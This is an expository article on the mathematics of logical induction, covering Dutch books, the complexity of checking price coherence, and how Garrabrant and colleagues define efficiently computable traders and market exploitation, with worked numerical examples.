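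For each country, the sentences "this country is red", "this country is green" and "this country is blue" each have a price of a third of a dollar. Every sentence saying that a country doesn't have two particular colours at once, or that two neighbours don't share a particular colour, has a price of $1. A country's three colours exclude one another and their prices add up to a dollar, so the country has exactly one colour in any world with positive weight. Neighbours also have different colours in every such world, so each one is a correct colouring. Conversely, rotating the colours of a correct colouring gives two more, and putting a weight of a third on each of the three gives exactly these prices. So the prices are coherent exactly when the map has a correct colouring.

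In practice, programs for testing coherence are designed to avoid listing all the worlds. The method Finger describes starts with a few worlds, solves the small linear program, and uses the solution to look for another world that would improve the fit. It stops when the prices fit or when no further world would help. Georgakopoulos and colleagues found that a related method needs at most about *m*² log *m* rounds for *m* sentences, up to a constant factor. But each round includes an NP-complete search for a world in which the proposed bets lose money.

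A Dutch book is a short list of numbers, but it is not the kind of short certificate that NP requires. Checking it means verifying that the bets win in every world, and no known method always does this quickly. Certifying that prices are incoherent is therefore a coNP problem, like certifying that a sentence is a tautology.

### Matching bets on logical formulas

An auctioneer who matches other people's bets has much the same problem as the bettor. *Betting Boolean-Style* (Fortnow, Kilian and colleagues, 2003) studies a market where traders offer to buy or sell shares of any sentence built from "and", "or" and "not", and the auctioneer looks for orders to accept without risking a loss in any world. Suppose one trader offers to sell "A and B" at 20 cents, another offers to sell "A and not-B" at 10 cents, and a third wants to buy A at 40 cents. The auctioneer can accept all three orders and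 keep 10 cents, because the first two shares together pay the same amount as a share of A.

Fortnow and colleagues worked out how hard it is to decide whether such a match exists. In the table, *n* is the total length of the orders, and the basic events are the simple statements that traders use to build their sentences.

| Basic events | Auctioneer may fill part of an order | Auctioneer must fill an order completely or not at all |
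|---|---|---|
| About log *n* | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Up to *n* | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

When there are only about log *n* basic events, there are few enough worlds to write out the linear program in full. With more events, even a single order can make the auctioneer's problem hard. Suppose someone offers 50 cents for a share of a complicated sentence. The auctioneer can safely sell the share only if the sentence is false in every world, and deciding that is coNP-complete. If a reasoner trades any fraction of a share at its posted prices, bettors are in the same position as an auctioneer who may fill part of an order.

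Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems that contains both NP and coNP and is probably larger than either. When orders are all-or-nothing, the auctioneer has to decide whether some choice of orders is safe in all worlds. Even after guessing the right orders, the auctioneer still has to check them against every world. Fortnow and colleagues prove that the problem remains this hard even if every sentence is three basic events, or their negations, joined by "and".

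All these results concern the worst case. Many lists are easy, and a bettor might find a guaranteed profit by combining "A and B" with "A and not-B", without listing any worlds.

### Sentences of arithmetic

Checking every world always works for sentences built from "and", "or" and "not", but not for sentences of arithmetic. Suppose a list has only one price, $1 for a sentence S. That price is coherent exactly when the axioms don't refute S, because S is then true in some world consistent with them. No program can decide for every S whether the axioms refute it, so no program can decide for every list whether the prices are coherent. Similarly, Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a limited reasoner can check part of a world against the finitely many sentences proved so far, but can't tell whether the whole world is consistent with the theory.

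A program can still confirm that prices are incoherent, given enough time. It can search through all proofs, delete the worlds that each new proof rules out, and solve the linear program again. A finite list of sentences has finitely many combinations of truth values, and each inconsistent combination is ruled out by some proof. The program will therefore eventually find a guaranteed profit if the prices are incoherent, but it will search forever if they are coherent.

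### Bettors who already have the answer

Incoherent prices may do no harm if nobody can find the winning bets in time. Fortnow and colleagues similarly proposed, as a topic for future research, that a market might count as being in "computational equilibrium" if no player with limited computing power can find a strategy that makes them better off. For a single list of prices, the corresponding rule would be to fault the prices only if some fast program can make a sure profit from them.

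This rule rejects exactly the same lists as the classical one. If a list is incoherent, it has a Dutch book, which is a finite list of numbers, and some program simply prints those numbers. That program doesn't check any worlds or search for a proof, so it runs in constant time and meets any reasonable time limit. The hardness results don't rule it out, because they concern programs that must give the right answer for every list they receive, while this one only needs the answer for a single list and has it built in.

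This holds even if nobody knows which program it is. Cryptographers have the same problem with hash functions, which turn files of any length into short codes of a fixed length. There are more files than codes, so at least two files must have the same code, and a program that contains both files can print them immediately. Rogaway (2006), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, observes that such a program always exists, but "us humans might be unable to write it down". Rogaway therefore states security theorems in terms of an explicit method for turning an attack on a system into a pair of files with the same code. A betting test could likewise count only the bettors that someone knows how to write down. But its results would then depend on what people know, much as the results of Hacking's test depend on what the reasoner has noticed.

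Limiting the program's length as well as its running time would not help much either. For and-or-not sentences, the theory of linear programming guarantees a winning set of bets whose size is at most polynomial in the size of the price list. A length limit that allows a program to store the price list and do some work on it could easily also allow a program that stores the winning bets.

Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by applying the time limit to an infinite sequence of bets. A program can't store all of them, so it has to compute the later ones, and a bettor that computes them too slowly exceeds the limit.

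## What counts as an efficiently computable trader?

The test in Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) is that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit. The phrase "polynomial-time trader" is slightly misleading, because placing a bet involves picking a sentence, finding out its price, deciding how many shares to buy, and learning whether the sentence is true. The definition in Garrabrant et al. (2016) only requires the trader to write down a formula for its orders in polynomial time. The trader does not have to compute the prices in the formula, or even the number of shares it ends up buying.

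### Markets and deductive processes

A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence a rational price between 0 and 1, so a computer can handle the prices exactly. There are no other conditions, so prices may be incoherent, swing from one day to the next, and take any finite amount of time to compute. Since there are infinitely many sentences, a price list is a program that returns the price of any sentence on request. In the market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on a given day, so one could write out that day's list in full.

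"Logical Induction" describes the reasoner behind the market as someone filling in a spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a new column each day. The prices in the cells record what the reasoner already believes, as distinct from what it could work out. Most people know at once that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" is true, but if the sum has many more ones, they have to count. Today's column holds what they believe before counting, and the answer goes into a later column.

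A deductive process is any computable sequence of finite lists of sentences in which no sentence is ever removed. The definition does not mention proofs. In the intended use, the lists eventually rule out every world that conflicts with a fixed set of axioms, and no other worlds. The standard example uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and the list on day *n* contains every theorem that has a proof of at most *n* characters. Another example is a database to which mathematicians submit computer-checked proofs.

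Plausible worlds only have to follow the logical rules for "and", "or" and "not", so a sentence that begins "for every number" counts as a single unit with no inner structure. A plausible world can make "every number is even" true and "3 is even" false until the process lists a sentence that connects the two. The process therefore has to supply the ordinary rules for "every" and "some" as well as the facts of arithmetic.

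### Formulas in the prices

Write P₅(A) for the price of sentence A on day 5. A trader's program uses P₅(A) as a placeholder, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a price feature, and combines such placeholders into a formula. The value of the formula is the number of shares to buy, and a negative value means a sale. A formula for day *n* can refer to prices on day *n* and on any earlier day. It may use only these ingredients:

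- price placeholders and rational numbers;
- addition and multiplication;
- the larger of two quantities, max(*x*, *y*);
- the "safe reciprocal", 1/max(1, *x*).

A quantity with a formula of this kind is an expressible feature. One example is max(0, P₆(A) − P₇(B)), which equals 0.3 if A cost 50 cents on day 6 and B costs 20 cents on day 7. It equals zero if B costs more than A did.

Other operations follow from these. For instance, the smaller of *x* and *y* is −max(−*x*, −*y*). A trader can't divide by every quantity, because 1/*x* grows without limit as *x* approaches zero, while the safe reciprocal never exceeds 1. But it can divide by any quantity that cannot fall below some fixed positive number. If *y* is always at least 0.1, then 10*x*/max(1, 10*y*) equals *x*/*y*. A trader could use this to calculate the probability of A given B, which is the price of "A and B" divided by the price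 of B. If those prices are 20 and 40 cents, the formula gives 10 × 0.2/max(1, 4), or 0.5.

All these operations are continuous, so a tiny change in prices never makes an order jump. (The market needs this because it has to set prices that already take the day's orders into account.) A trader therefore cannot follow the rule "buy one share if A costs less than 45 cents", but it can use a ramp:

min(1, max(0, 20 × (0.45 − Pₙ(A))))

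This formula buys nothing at 45 cents or above, half a share at 42.5 cents, and a whole share at 40 cents or below.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their list of operations "somewhat arbitrary". They need formulas that are continuous, quick to write down, and expressive enough to detect many kinds of faults in prices. They cannot allow every continuous function, because no program can list them all.

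### Trading strategies and the cash term

A trading strategy for day *n* consists of a finite list of sentences and a cash term. Each sentence has an expressible feature that gives the number of shares, and the cash term records what the trader pays or receives. Suppose that under these features a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The trader pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, so the cash term is −$2.47.

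If the strategy buys *x*₁ shares of A₁, *x*₂ shares of A₂ and so on, the cash term is

*c* = −(*x*₁ × Pₙ(A₁) + *x*₂ × Pₙ(A₂) + …).

The quantities and prices completely determine the cash term, so the program does not need to write it. The cash term also makes every strategy worth exactly zero at the day's prices, so a trader can gain only if its shares have a different value in the plausible worlds than at market prices.

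The simplest useful strategy compares the prices of a sentence A and its double negation, "not-not-A", which is true in exactly the same plausible worlds. If A costs *a* and not-not-A costs *b* on day 5, the strategy buys *b* − *a* shares of A and *a* − *b* shares of not-not-A.

If A costs 50 cents and not-not-A costs 60, the trader buys 0.1 of a share of A for 5 cents and sells 0.1 of a share of not-not-A for 6 cents. If A is true, the trader collects 10 cents on A and owes 10 cents on not-not-A. If A is false, neither share pays. The trader therefore keeps one cent in every plausible world.

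The same formula works when the prices are reversed. With A at 60 cents and not-not-A at 50, *b* − *a* is −0.1, so the trader sells A, buys not-not-A and again makes one cent. The cash term is −(*b* − *a*)*a* − (*a* − *b*)*b*, which simplifies to (*b* − *a*)². A gap of 20 cents earns 4 cents, and a gap of 1 cent earns a hundredth of a cent. The trade shrinks smoothly to zero as the prices become equal, and the formula needs no separate rule for deciding which sentence is cheaper.

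A trader is an infinite sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program, given *n*, writes out the strategy for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. The program for the double-negation trader just prints the formula with *n* in place of 5. If the prices stay at 50 and 60 cents, the trader earns a cent a day.

### Which work counts towards the limit?

The time limit applies to the program that writes the strategy. Within that limit, it must choose the sentences, do any calculations the choice depends on, and write out the formulas. Long sentences take longer to write, but a short sentence can be about a very long computation. For example, a trader can write "the digit of pi at position 10 to the power 10ⁿ is a 7" without computing any digits.

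The program writes Pₙ(A) as a symbol and never computes its value. Even if the market needed a trillion years to compute its day 10 prices, a trader could refer to any of them in a few characters. Similarly, a bettor can read the odds without repeating the bookmaker's calculations.

A trader can do more than its program could do alone, because it can use market prices without computing them. Suppose that each day a simple rule produces a map with *n* countries, and that a market which takes a very long time to compute its prices correctly prices "map *n* has a correct three-colouring" at $1 or $0. The market also prices a second sentence, "a search of all colourings of map *n* will find a correct one", at 50 cents every day. The trader's program may be unable to tell which maps have a correct colouring, but it can write a formula that subtracts the second price from the first and buys that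 many shares of the second sentence. If the map has a colouring, the trader pays 25 cents for half a share that is worth 50 cents. If it doesn't, the trader sells half a share for 25 cents and owes nothing. Either way, it makes 25 cents that day by using the answer the market has already computed.

However, the program writes its orders before today's prices are available, so it cannot find the most overpriced sentence and write an order for that one alone. It has to write an order for every candidate and use formulas that reduce the unwanted orders to zero. Since it must write them all within the time limit, it can include only polynomially many sentences.

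Calculating the value of the formulas doesn't count towards the limit either, and it can take much longer than writing them. For example, a program can call a price of 50 cents *v*₀, define *v*₁ as *v*₀ × *v*₀, *v*₂ as *v*₁ × *v*₁, and so on. After 100 squarings, the exact result has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) binary digits after the point. An order of that size is still valid, even though it has too many digits for anyone to write out.

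Each trader has its own polynomial limit on running time, so a trader that takes *n*² steps on day *n* and one that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ are both efficiently computable. There is no general way to tell from a program's text whether it runs within some polynomial, so Garrabrant and colleagues pair every program with every polynomial *f* and run the program for at most *f*(*n*) steps on day *n*. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade that day. Every such pair is an efficiently computable trader, and every efficiently computable trader appears among these pairs with a large enough polynomial.

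A program may also contain any finite table of facts, because a fixed table adds only a fixed amount of computation. In one proof, Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader that waits to buy until a certain day *s*, by which time the prices it needs have nearly settled, and they write *s* directly into its program. They also prove that no program can calculate, for every provable sentence, how long the price in an unexploitable market takes to settle near $1. As with a Dutch book, a suitable trader only has to exist, even if nobody can find it.

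### Why the day number is in unary

Garrabrant and colleagues require a trader's running time to be polynomial in *n* itself, which is equivalent to giving the trader *n* in unary, as a row of *n* ones. The encoding matters because polynomial time is defined by the length of the input. If a trader received *n* in binary, its running time would have to be polynomial in the number of binary digits, which grows only as fast as the logarithm of *n*. The number 1,000,000, for example, has only 20 binary digits.

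The table shows how much time a trader would have on various days if its limit were the square of the input's length.

| Day | Length in binary | Steps with binary input | Steps with unary input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 digits | 100 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 20 digits | 400 | 1 trillion |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 digits | 900 | 10¹⁸ |

With binary input, the trader on day 1,000,000 would have one step for every 2,500 days of price history. A higher power would help for a while, but *n* eventually outgrows any fixed power of its number of digits. The trader would then have too few steps to write a formula that mentions every past day, or even to read *n* written as a row of ones.

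Unary input makes some searches easy. A trader can test whether *n* is prime by trying every divisor up to its square root, which takes at most a thousand divisions on day 1,000,000. It can also check every row of a truth table for a sentence with about log *n* basic parts, since 20 parts give roughly a million rows. Unary input doesn't make problems of size *n* any easier, so trial division on a number with *n* digits is still far beyond the trader's limit.

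### How a trader keeps track of its holdings

Many traders must track how many shares they own. Garrabrant and colleagues use such a trader to show that prices in an unexploitable market converge. It buys shares in a sentence when the price is low and sells them when the price is high. It never holds more than one share, which keeps its risk from growing.

Suppose "low" means 40 cents and "high" means 60. Let *L*ₙ be the ramp given earlier, which rises from 0 to 1 as the price falls from 45 cents to 40. Let *U*ₙ be a similar ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as the price climbs from 55 cents to 60. If *H*ₙ is the number of shares held after day *n*, the day's purchase *T*ₙ and the new holding are

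*T*ₙ = (1 − *H*ₙ₋₁) × *L*ₙ − *H*ₙ₋₁ × *U*ₙ

*H*ₙ = *H*ₙ₋₁ + *T*ₙ.

The trader starts with nothing and makes no trade on day 1.

| Day | Price of A | Order | Shares held | Total cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 cents | Buys 0.6 | 0.6 | −25.2 cents |
| 3 | 38 cents | Buys 0.4 | 1.0 | −40.4 cents |
| 4 | 50 cents | None | 1.0 | −40.4 cents |
| 5 | 57 cents | Sells 0.4 | 0.6 | −17.6 cents |
| 6 | 62 cents | Sells 0.6 | 0 | +19.6 cents |

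On day 6 the trader has to sell 0.6 of a share, but its program can't look this number up because it was never given the prices that produced it. Instead, the program outputs a formula that calculates the holding starting from day 1. The strategy for day 6 therefore repeats the definitions for all the earlier days and adds those for day 6.

Whether this fits within the time limit depends on the notation. In the definition of *H*ₙ, the previous holding appears three times, once by itself and twice inside *T*ₙ. If the program replaced each *H* by its full definition, the formula would roughly triple in length each day. By day 30 it would contain around 7 × 10¹³ copies of the first holding.

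Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by letting a strategy consist of several lines. Each line names a quantity, and later lines can use the name instead of repeating the definition. In their version of this trader, the strategy for day *n* takes 3*n* + 2 short lines, three for each day and two to start the sequence. Formulas for orders on different sentences can also share these definitions.

For this trader, algebra would also keep the formula short, but that doesn't always work. Repeated squaring takes *n* lines to raise a price to the power 2ⁿ. Without names for the intermediate results, any formula for the same quantity needs at least 2ⁿ copies of the price. Named lines also let a trader place enormous orders. Starting from 2, nine squarings give an order for 2⁵¹² shares, a number with 155 digits. The time limit allows such orders and a trader has no fixed budget, but the condition on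 losses in the definition of exploitation rules out traders who risk too much.

A trader can also repeat its work from all earlier days and remain efficient when the definitions become longer over time. If the lines for day *i* take *i*² steps to write, then writing all the lines up to day *n* takes about *n*³/3 steps, which is still polynomial in *n*.

### What the trader knows about proofs

In the standard definition, the trader's program receives only the number of the day, not the list of proved sentences. But the deductive process is computable, so the program can contain a copy of it and run the copy within its own time limit.

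That copy can fall far behind. Suppose that on day *n* the process lists the theorems of arithmetic with proofs of at most *n* characters, which it finds by checking every string up to that length in an alphabet of 50 symbols. Even if each check takes one step, the list for day 10 requires about 10¹⁷ steps. On day 1,000,000, a trader with *n*² steps could get only as far as the list for day 7, and a trader with *n*³ steps only as far as the list for day 10.

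Garrabrant and colleagues handle the delay with a function they call "maybe open". On day *n*, the trader checks, for each day *m* up to *n*, whether the sentences proved by day *m* imply an earlier sentence or its negation. It spends at most *n* steps on each check, so the whole search takes about *n*² steps. If any check finds such an implication, the trader treats the earlier sentence as settled. Otherwise, it treats the sentence as possibly still open.

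The function may mark a sentence as settled later than the process settles it, but it eventually marks every settled sentence and never marks an open one. The trader can use the function to limit its risk, for example by never having more than one share's worth of purchases that might still be open. A delay ties up the trader's money for longer, which slows its profits but does not stop them.

A trader can use the same method to get prices from long ago, because the market is computable and the trader's program can contain a copy of it. In another proof, Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader that divides its money among many investments. It recomputes the old trades to check which investments now guarantee a profit, then writes the results into its formulas as fixed numbers. This recomputation counts towards the time limit, unlike the placeholder for today's price.

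A natural variant gives the program the previous day's list of proved sentences as a second input. The program's running time must then be polynomial in *n* plus the total length of the list. This matters most when the facts do not come from a program. Suppose a sensor records a random bit each day and the deductive process outputs it. The process is no longer computable, so it falls outside the standard definition, and a trader could not reproduce the bits by running a copy of the process. In the variant, the trader can read the bits in yesterday's list and use them in today's strategy.

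The change affects the trader's time limit as well as its knowledge. If the list has 2ⁿ symbols, a trader has time polynomial in 2ⁿ and can check every row of the truth table for a sentence with *n* basic parts. A deductive process that publishes more therefore lets traders compute more, even if most of what it publishes is useless to them.

### Other ways to define a trader's orders

In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues define a strategy more loosely, as a continuous function from prices to orders, expressible in a computable language. They add that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. In the longer 2016 paper, they suggest several other kinds of trader but do not work out the details.

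One suggestion is to allow only piecewise-linear formulas. This rules out the safe reciprocal and multiplying one price by another. The double-negation trader still works, because the number of shares it orders is the difference between two prices. The trader that buys low and sells high multiplies its holding by a ramp, but it can instead buy min(1 − *H*ₙ₋₁, *L*ₙ) shares and sell min(*H*ₙ₋₁, *U*ₙ). Its holding still stays between zero and one share, and it still completes its purchases at 40 cents and its sales at 60.

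A strategy could also specify a range of acceptable orders instead of a single order. For example, a trader might buy one share whenever the price is below 50 cents, sell one whenever it is above 50 cents, and accept any order between those two at exactly 50 cents. A formula that gives only one order at each price cannot do this, because the order would have to jump at 50 cents. *Market Logic I*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a closely related definition, in which traders can follow any strategy to which Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies and can change strategies from day to day for any reason. The market-maker predicts the day's combined orders perfectly and chooses prices that leave it with no risk of loss.

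Another definition would give the program "oracle access" to the prices, meaning it could request any price and receive it in one step. It would then output a number of shares instead of a formula. Such a program could use one price to decide which sentence to look at next, which the standard trader cannot do with today's prices. It would also have to do its own arithmetic within the time limit. But a program that reads exact prices can follow a rule that jumps at 45 cents, so this version would need some other way to keep the orders continuous.

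Traders might also ask for random samples of a sentence's truth value instead of seeing any prices. If a sentence costs 70 cents, each sample is "true" with probability 0.7 and "false" with probability 0.3. The trader's orders would then depend on chance, so the market would pass the test only if, with probability one, no such trader exploits it.

This version can reproduce the double-negation strategy. The trader samples A and not-not-A once each, independently. If only the second sample is true, it buys a share of A and sells a share of not-not-A. If only the first is true, it does the opposite, and if the samples agree, it does nothing. At prices of 50 and 60 cents, the first trade has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and the opposite trade has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. On average, the trader therefore buys 0.1 of a share of A and sells 0.1 of a share of not-not-A, the same amounts as the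 formula. Individual orders are for whole shares, but their average changes smoothly with the prices.

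## When does a trader exploit a market?

A trader's net worth is its cash plus the value of its shares. The shares can be worth different amounts in different plausible worlds. In a world *W*, the net worth after day *n* is

*W*(*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₙ),

where *T*ᵢ is the trader's order on day *i*, including the cash it paid or received, and *W* determines which shares pay.

Now collect these figures for every day and for every world that is plausible on that day. By the definition that Garrabrant and colleagues give, the trader exploits the market if the collection has a lower bound but no upper bound:

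- for some amount *b*, the net worth is at least −*b* on every day and in every world plausible on that day;
- for every amount *M*, however large, there is a day and a world plausible on that day in which the net worth is more than *M*.

Nobody has to name *b* in advance. The deductive process determines which worlds are plausible, so a trader may exploit a market relative to one process but not another.

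### Shares that pay and shares that never do

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. The deductive process doesn't prove the sentence until day 10.

| Day | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 9 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
| 10 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 1,000 | $500.00 | $500.00 |

The trader is never down more than $4.50, and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market. If the process never settled the sentence, the trader's worst-case value would keep falling by 50 cents a day, and the same purchases would not count as exploitation.

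A trader can exploit a market without ever collecting the dollar that a share would pay once the process proved its sentence. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. At first, both sentences are false in some plausible world, where the trader has lost its $5. Once the process proves "A or B", at least one of them is true in every remaining plausible world. The trader is then $5 ahead if one is true and $15 ahead if both are.

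If the market keeps offering these prices, the trader can exploit it by repeating the purchase every day. Its cash falls by $5 a day forever, neither sentence ever pays out, and it can't sell its shares at a profit while the prices stay the same. The gain still counts under the definition because the shares are worth more than they cost in every plausible world.

### Why the losses need a limit

Without the lower bound, a trader could exploit sensible prices by doubling its stake after every loss. Suppose a market prices a series of sentences about remote digits of pi at 50 cents each, and their truth values look like coin tosses. The trader buys one share of the first sentence and waits to learn whether it is true. If it loses, it buys two shares of the next sentence, then four, and so on. The first win recovers all the losses and leaves a profit of 50 cents. The trader then starts again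 with one share, so its total profit grows without limit.

The trader's losses also have no limit. Twenty losing bets in a row would put it $524,287.50 down on that round. Earlier winnings don't cover such losses in the long run. After *c* successful rounds the trader has *c*/2 dollars, and for real coin tosses the chance that the next round opens with a losing streak costing ten times that amount is at least about 1 in 20*c*. The sum of these chances grows without limit as *c* increases, so such streaks keep occurring, and each leaves the trader far below zero.

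Financial economists ran into the same difficulty. Harrison and Kreps pointed out in 1979 that doubling strategies create arbitrage in essentially any continuous-time model of asset prices, as *Convex duality and Orlicz spaces in expected utility maximization* (2017) recounts. The usual remedy is to allow only strategies whose wealth stays above some fixed level. *Negative Call Prices* (2012) notes that the problem also arises when trading happens at separate dates but never ends, as it does here.

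Game-theoretic probability, which derives the laws of chance from betting games, has a similar rule. *The generality of the zero-one laws* (2008) defines a betting strategy as "prudent" if its capital never drops below zero. Garrabrant and colleagues' traders start with nothing, but a loan of *b* dollars on the first day would make their condition equivalent to prudence.

The limit applies to plausible losses, so a trader can exceed it even if all its bets are good. In the earlier example, the market always charges 25 cents for "7ⁿ ends in 1", which is true on every fourth day. Suppose a trader buys a share on each of those days, but the process doesn't settle the sentence for day *n* until day *n*². By day 10,000 the trader has bought 2,500 shares. The process has settled 25 of them, for a profit of $18.75. In the worst plausible world, the other 2,475 are worthless and have cost $618.75,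 so the trader is down $600. This plausible loss grows without bound over time.

A trader can still exploit this market by waiting for each answer before buying again. Its first five purchases fall on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and 4,294,967,296, but the definition of exploitation doesn't depend on how quickly the trader profits.

The condition doesn't limit the size of an order that carries no risk. Suppose the gap between the prices of A and "not-not-A" is 10 cents on the first day and halves every day after that. The double-negation trader described earlier makes one cent on the first day, a quarter of a cent on the second, and only about 1.33 cents in total. A trader that starts with the same order and doubles it each day earns a cent every day without risk, so it exploits the market.

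### Why a finite profit is not enough

Suppose we take a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits and change the price of every sentence to zero on day 23. One trader can order a billion shares of "1 + 1 = 2" for free and end up a billion dollars ahead, and another can order a trillion. There is no upper limit on how much a trader can win that day, but each trader wins only a finite amount, so there is still no efficiently computable trader that exploits the market.

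Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether an efficiently computable trader can exploit it. Suppose such a trader exploits the market whose prices were spoiled on day 23. A second trader can then exploit the original market. Wherever the first trader's formulas mention a price from day 23 or earlier, the second trader's formulas contain the number from the spoiled market, so both place exactly the same orders. Only the cash they pay on day 23 differs. That is a fixed sum, so the second trader's possible net worth is also bounded below and unbounded above. So if no such trader can exploit the original market, none can exploit the spoiled one.

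It follows that no finite trading record can show that a trader exploits a market. A trader that is a million dollars ahead after a million days might never make another cent, or might lose everything the next day.

### Who checks the trader's net worth?

The time limit on writing orders doesn't cover working out what the resulting shares are worth. For any single day, this can be done in finite time by trying every combination of truth values for the sentences involved and discarding those that conflict with what the process has proved. But it can take far longer than the trader has.

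A trader may therefore exploit a market without being able to verify that it does. Suppose a fast program produces a tautology with *n* basic parts on each day *n*, and the market always charges 90 cents a share for it. A trader that buys one share a day gains 10 cents a day in every plausible world. Checking the day 100 tautology row by row in a truth table would take trillions of years, but the trader doesn't have to check it to make the profit.

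A computer can do even this unlimited checking because the definition uses plausible worlds. If the definition considered only worlds consistent with everything the axioms will ever prove, finding a trader's worst position on a single day could require answers that no program can compute in general. That definition would also hide the risk in the first example, because the buyer of "1 + 1 = 2" would never appear to be at a loss.

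### Gains in only some worlds

The limit on losses has to hold in every plausible world, but the unlimited gain need appear only in some of them. This difference didn't affect the examples so far, because the trader was eventually ahead in every plausible world, but it matters for sentences that the process never settles.

Suppose the process never refutes a sentence S, but the price of S falls towards zero. A trader buys one share when the price reaches 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. It spends less than a dollar, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … stays below 1 however many shares it buys. Because the process never refutes S, there is always a plausible world in which S is true and every share is worth a dollar.

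| Shares bought | Total spent | Net worth if S is false | Net worth if S is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 3 | $0.875 | −$0.875 | $2.125 |
| 10 | about $0.999 | about −$0.999 | about $9.001 |
| 100 | just under $1 | just above −$1 | just above $99 |

The trader's net worth never drops below −$1 and has no upper bound, so the trader exploits the market. To keep its orders continuous, it can buy each share gradually, starting when the price reaches the stated level and finishing when the price has halved again. This costs no more, and the trader still completes every purchase if the price tends to zero.

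Prices in an unexploitable market converge, as the previous section described, so the price of S has a limit, and this argument shows that the limit is above zero. The reverse trade, selling shares of an unproved sentence as its price rises towards $1, shows that a sentence the process never proves must have a limiting price below $1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism. They compare it with Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's advice to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths. Prices in an unexploitable market can violate the rule on a given day, as on day 23 above, but their limits satisfy it.

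The argument applies even to sentences that almost everyone believes are false. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't refute "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" unless it is inconsistent. A market based on Peano arithmetic must therefore keep the limiting price of that sentence above zero. If the price fell to zero, the trader would count as exploiting the market. But its shares would in fact be worthless and it would have lost nearly a dollar, so it is hard to describe this as taking the reasoner's money.

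Requiring the gain to appear in every plausible world would avoid this result, but it would also count some reasoners as unexploitable even though they are certain for no reason. Suppose the language includes names for an infinite sequence of bits that the axioms leave undetermined, and a reasoner is sure from the first day that every bit is 1, so it prices "the first bit is 1" at $1. In the world where all the bits are 1, its prices for statements about the bits are exactly right, so every trade in those statements is worth zero there, and no trader could gain from such trades in every world. The actual definition counts this reasoner as exploitable, because a trader can sell one share of "the first bit is 1" each day for $1, breaking even if the sentence is true and gaining $1 a day if it is false.

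### How exploitation differs from a Dutch book

| | Dutch book | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Bets | A finite set of bets | A possible order on every day, forever, at that day's prices |
| Worlds that count | All worlds consistent with the axioms | On each day, the worlds plausible on that day |
| Loss allowed | None in any world | Up to some fixed amount in any plausible world |
| Gain required | Some profit in every world | More than any fixed amount, though perhaps only in some worlds |

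Neither definition limits a trader's computing power. A trader whose orders take a trillion years to write can still exploit a market, but it doesn't count in the logical induction test, which covers only efficiently computable traders.

The test that Garrabrant and colleagues propose is easier to pass than the Dutch book test in most respects, but its rule about where gains appear is lenient to the trader, which makes the test harder for the reasoner to pass. Prices that are coherent every day and never change can still be exploited.

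### Prices that never change

In the simplest case, a reasoner treats the same unspecified bits as fair coin tosses. It prices each of the four possible values of the first two bits at 25 cents, each of the eight possible values of the first three bits at 12.5 cents, and so on, and it never changes these prices. Nobody can make a Dutch book against them, on one day or across several.

The forum post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* describes a trader that exploits such prices. Each day the trader sells whatever it holds for what it paid, then spends a dollar on the next opening in a list of all possible openings. Its net loss never exceeds a dollar. When it reaches an opening of 20 bits, its dollar buys 1,048,576 shares, so it is $1,048,575 ahead in every world where the bits begin that way. The gain grows without limit as the openings get longer.

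The argument works for any fixed, coherent list of prices. The first *m* bits can take 2ᵐ possible values, whose prices add up to $1, so at least one of them costs at most $1/2ᵐ. The limiting prices of a logical inductor are also a coherent list, so a reasoner that somehow posted them from the first day would fail the test that the logical inductor passes by approaching them gradually.

The post concludes that the definition is too strong and suggests two ways to weaken it. One is to require that the set of worlds in which the trader's gains are unbounded has positive probability. The other is to require that the trader's net worth tends to infinity in some world, which would exclude a trader that is usually a dollar down and only occasionally far ahead.

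Neither change is enough to protect the coin-toss prices. Every world contains exactly one opening of each length, so as the trader works through its list, it is far ahead at some point in every world. The worlds in which its gains have no limit therefore have probability 1. Another trader can satisfy the condition that net worth tend to infinity by buying and keeping one share each of "the first bit is 1", "the first two bits are 1", "the first three bits are 1", and so on. It spends less than a dollar in total, and its net worth rises with every purchase in the world where all the bits are 1. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2007) gives a general method of this kind for betting games, in which a player turns occasional peaks into steady growth by setting aside a dollar whenever its active capital exceeds two.

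The two conditions protect the coin-toss prices if a trader has to meet both in the same worlds. At constant coherent prices, a trader's average net worth over all worlds, weighted by those prices, is zero. A trader that can't lose more than $1 can therefore be $99 ahead on a given day in at most 1% of the worlds by weight, and $999 ahead in at most 0.1%, so its net worth can't tend to infinity across any set of worlds with positive weight.

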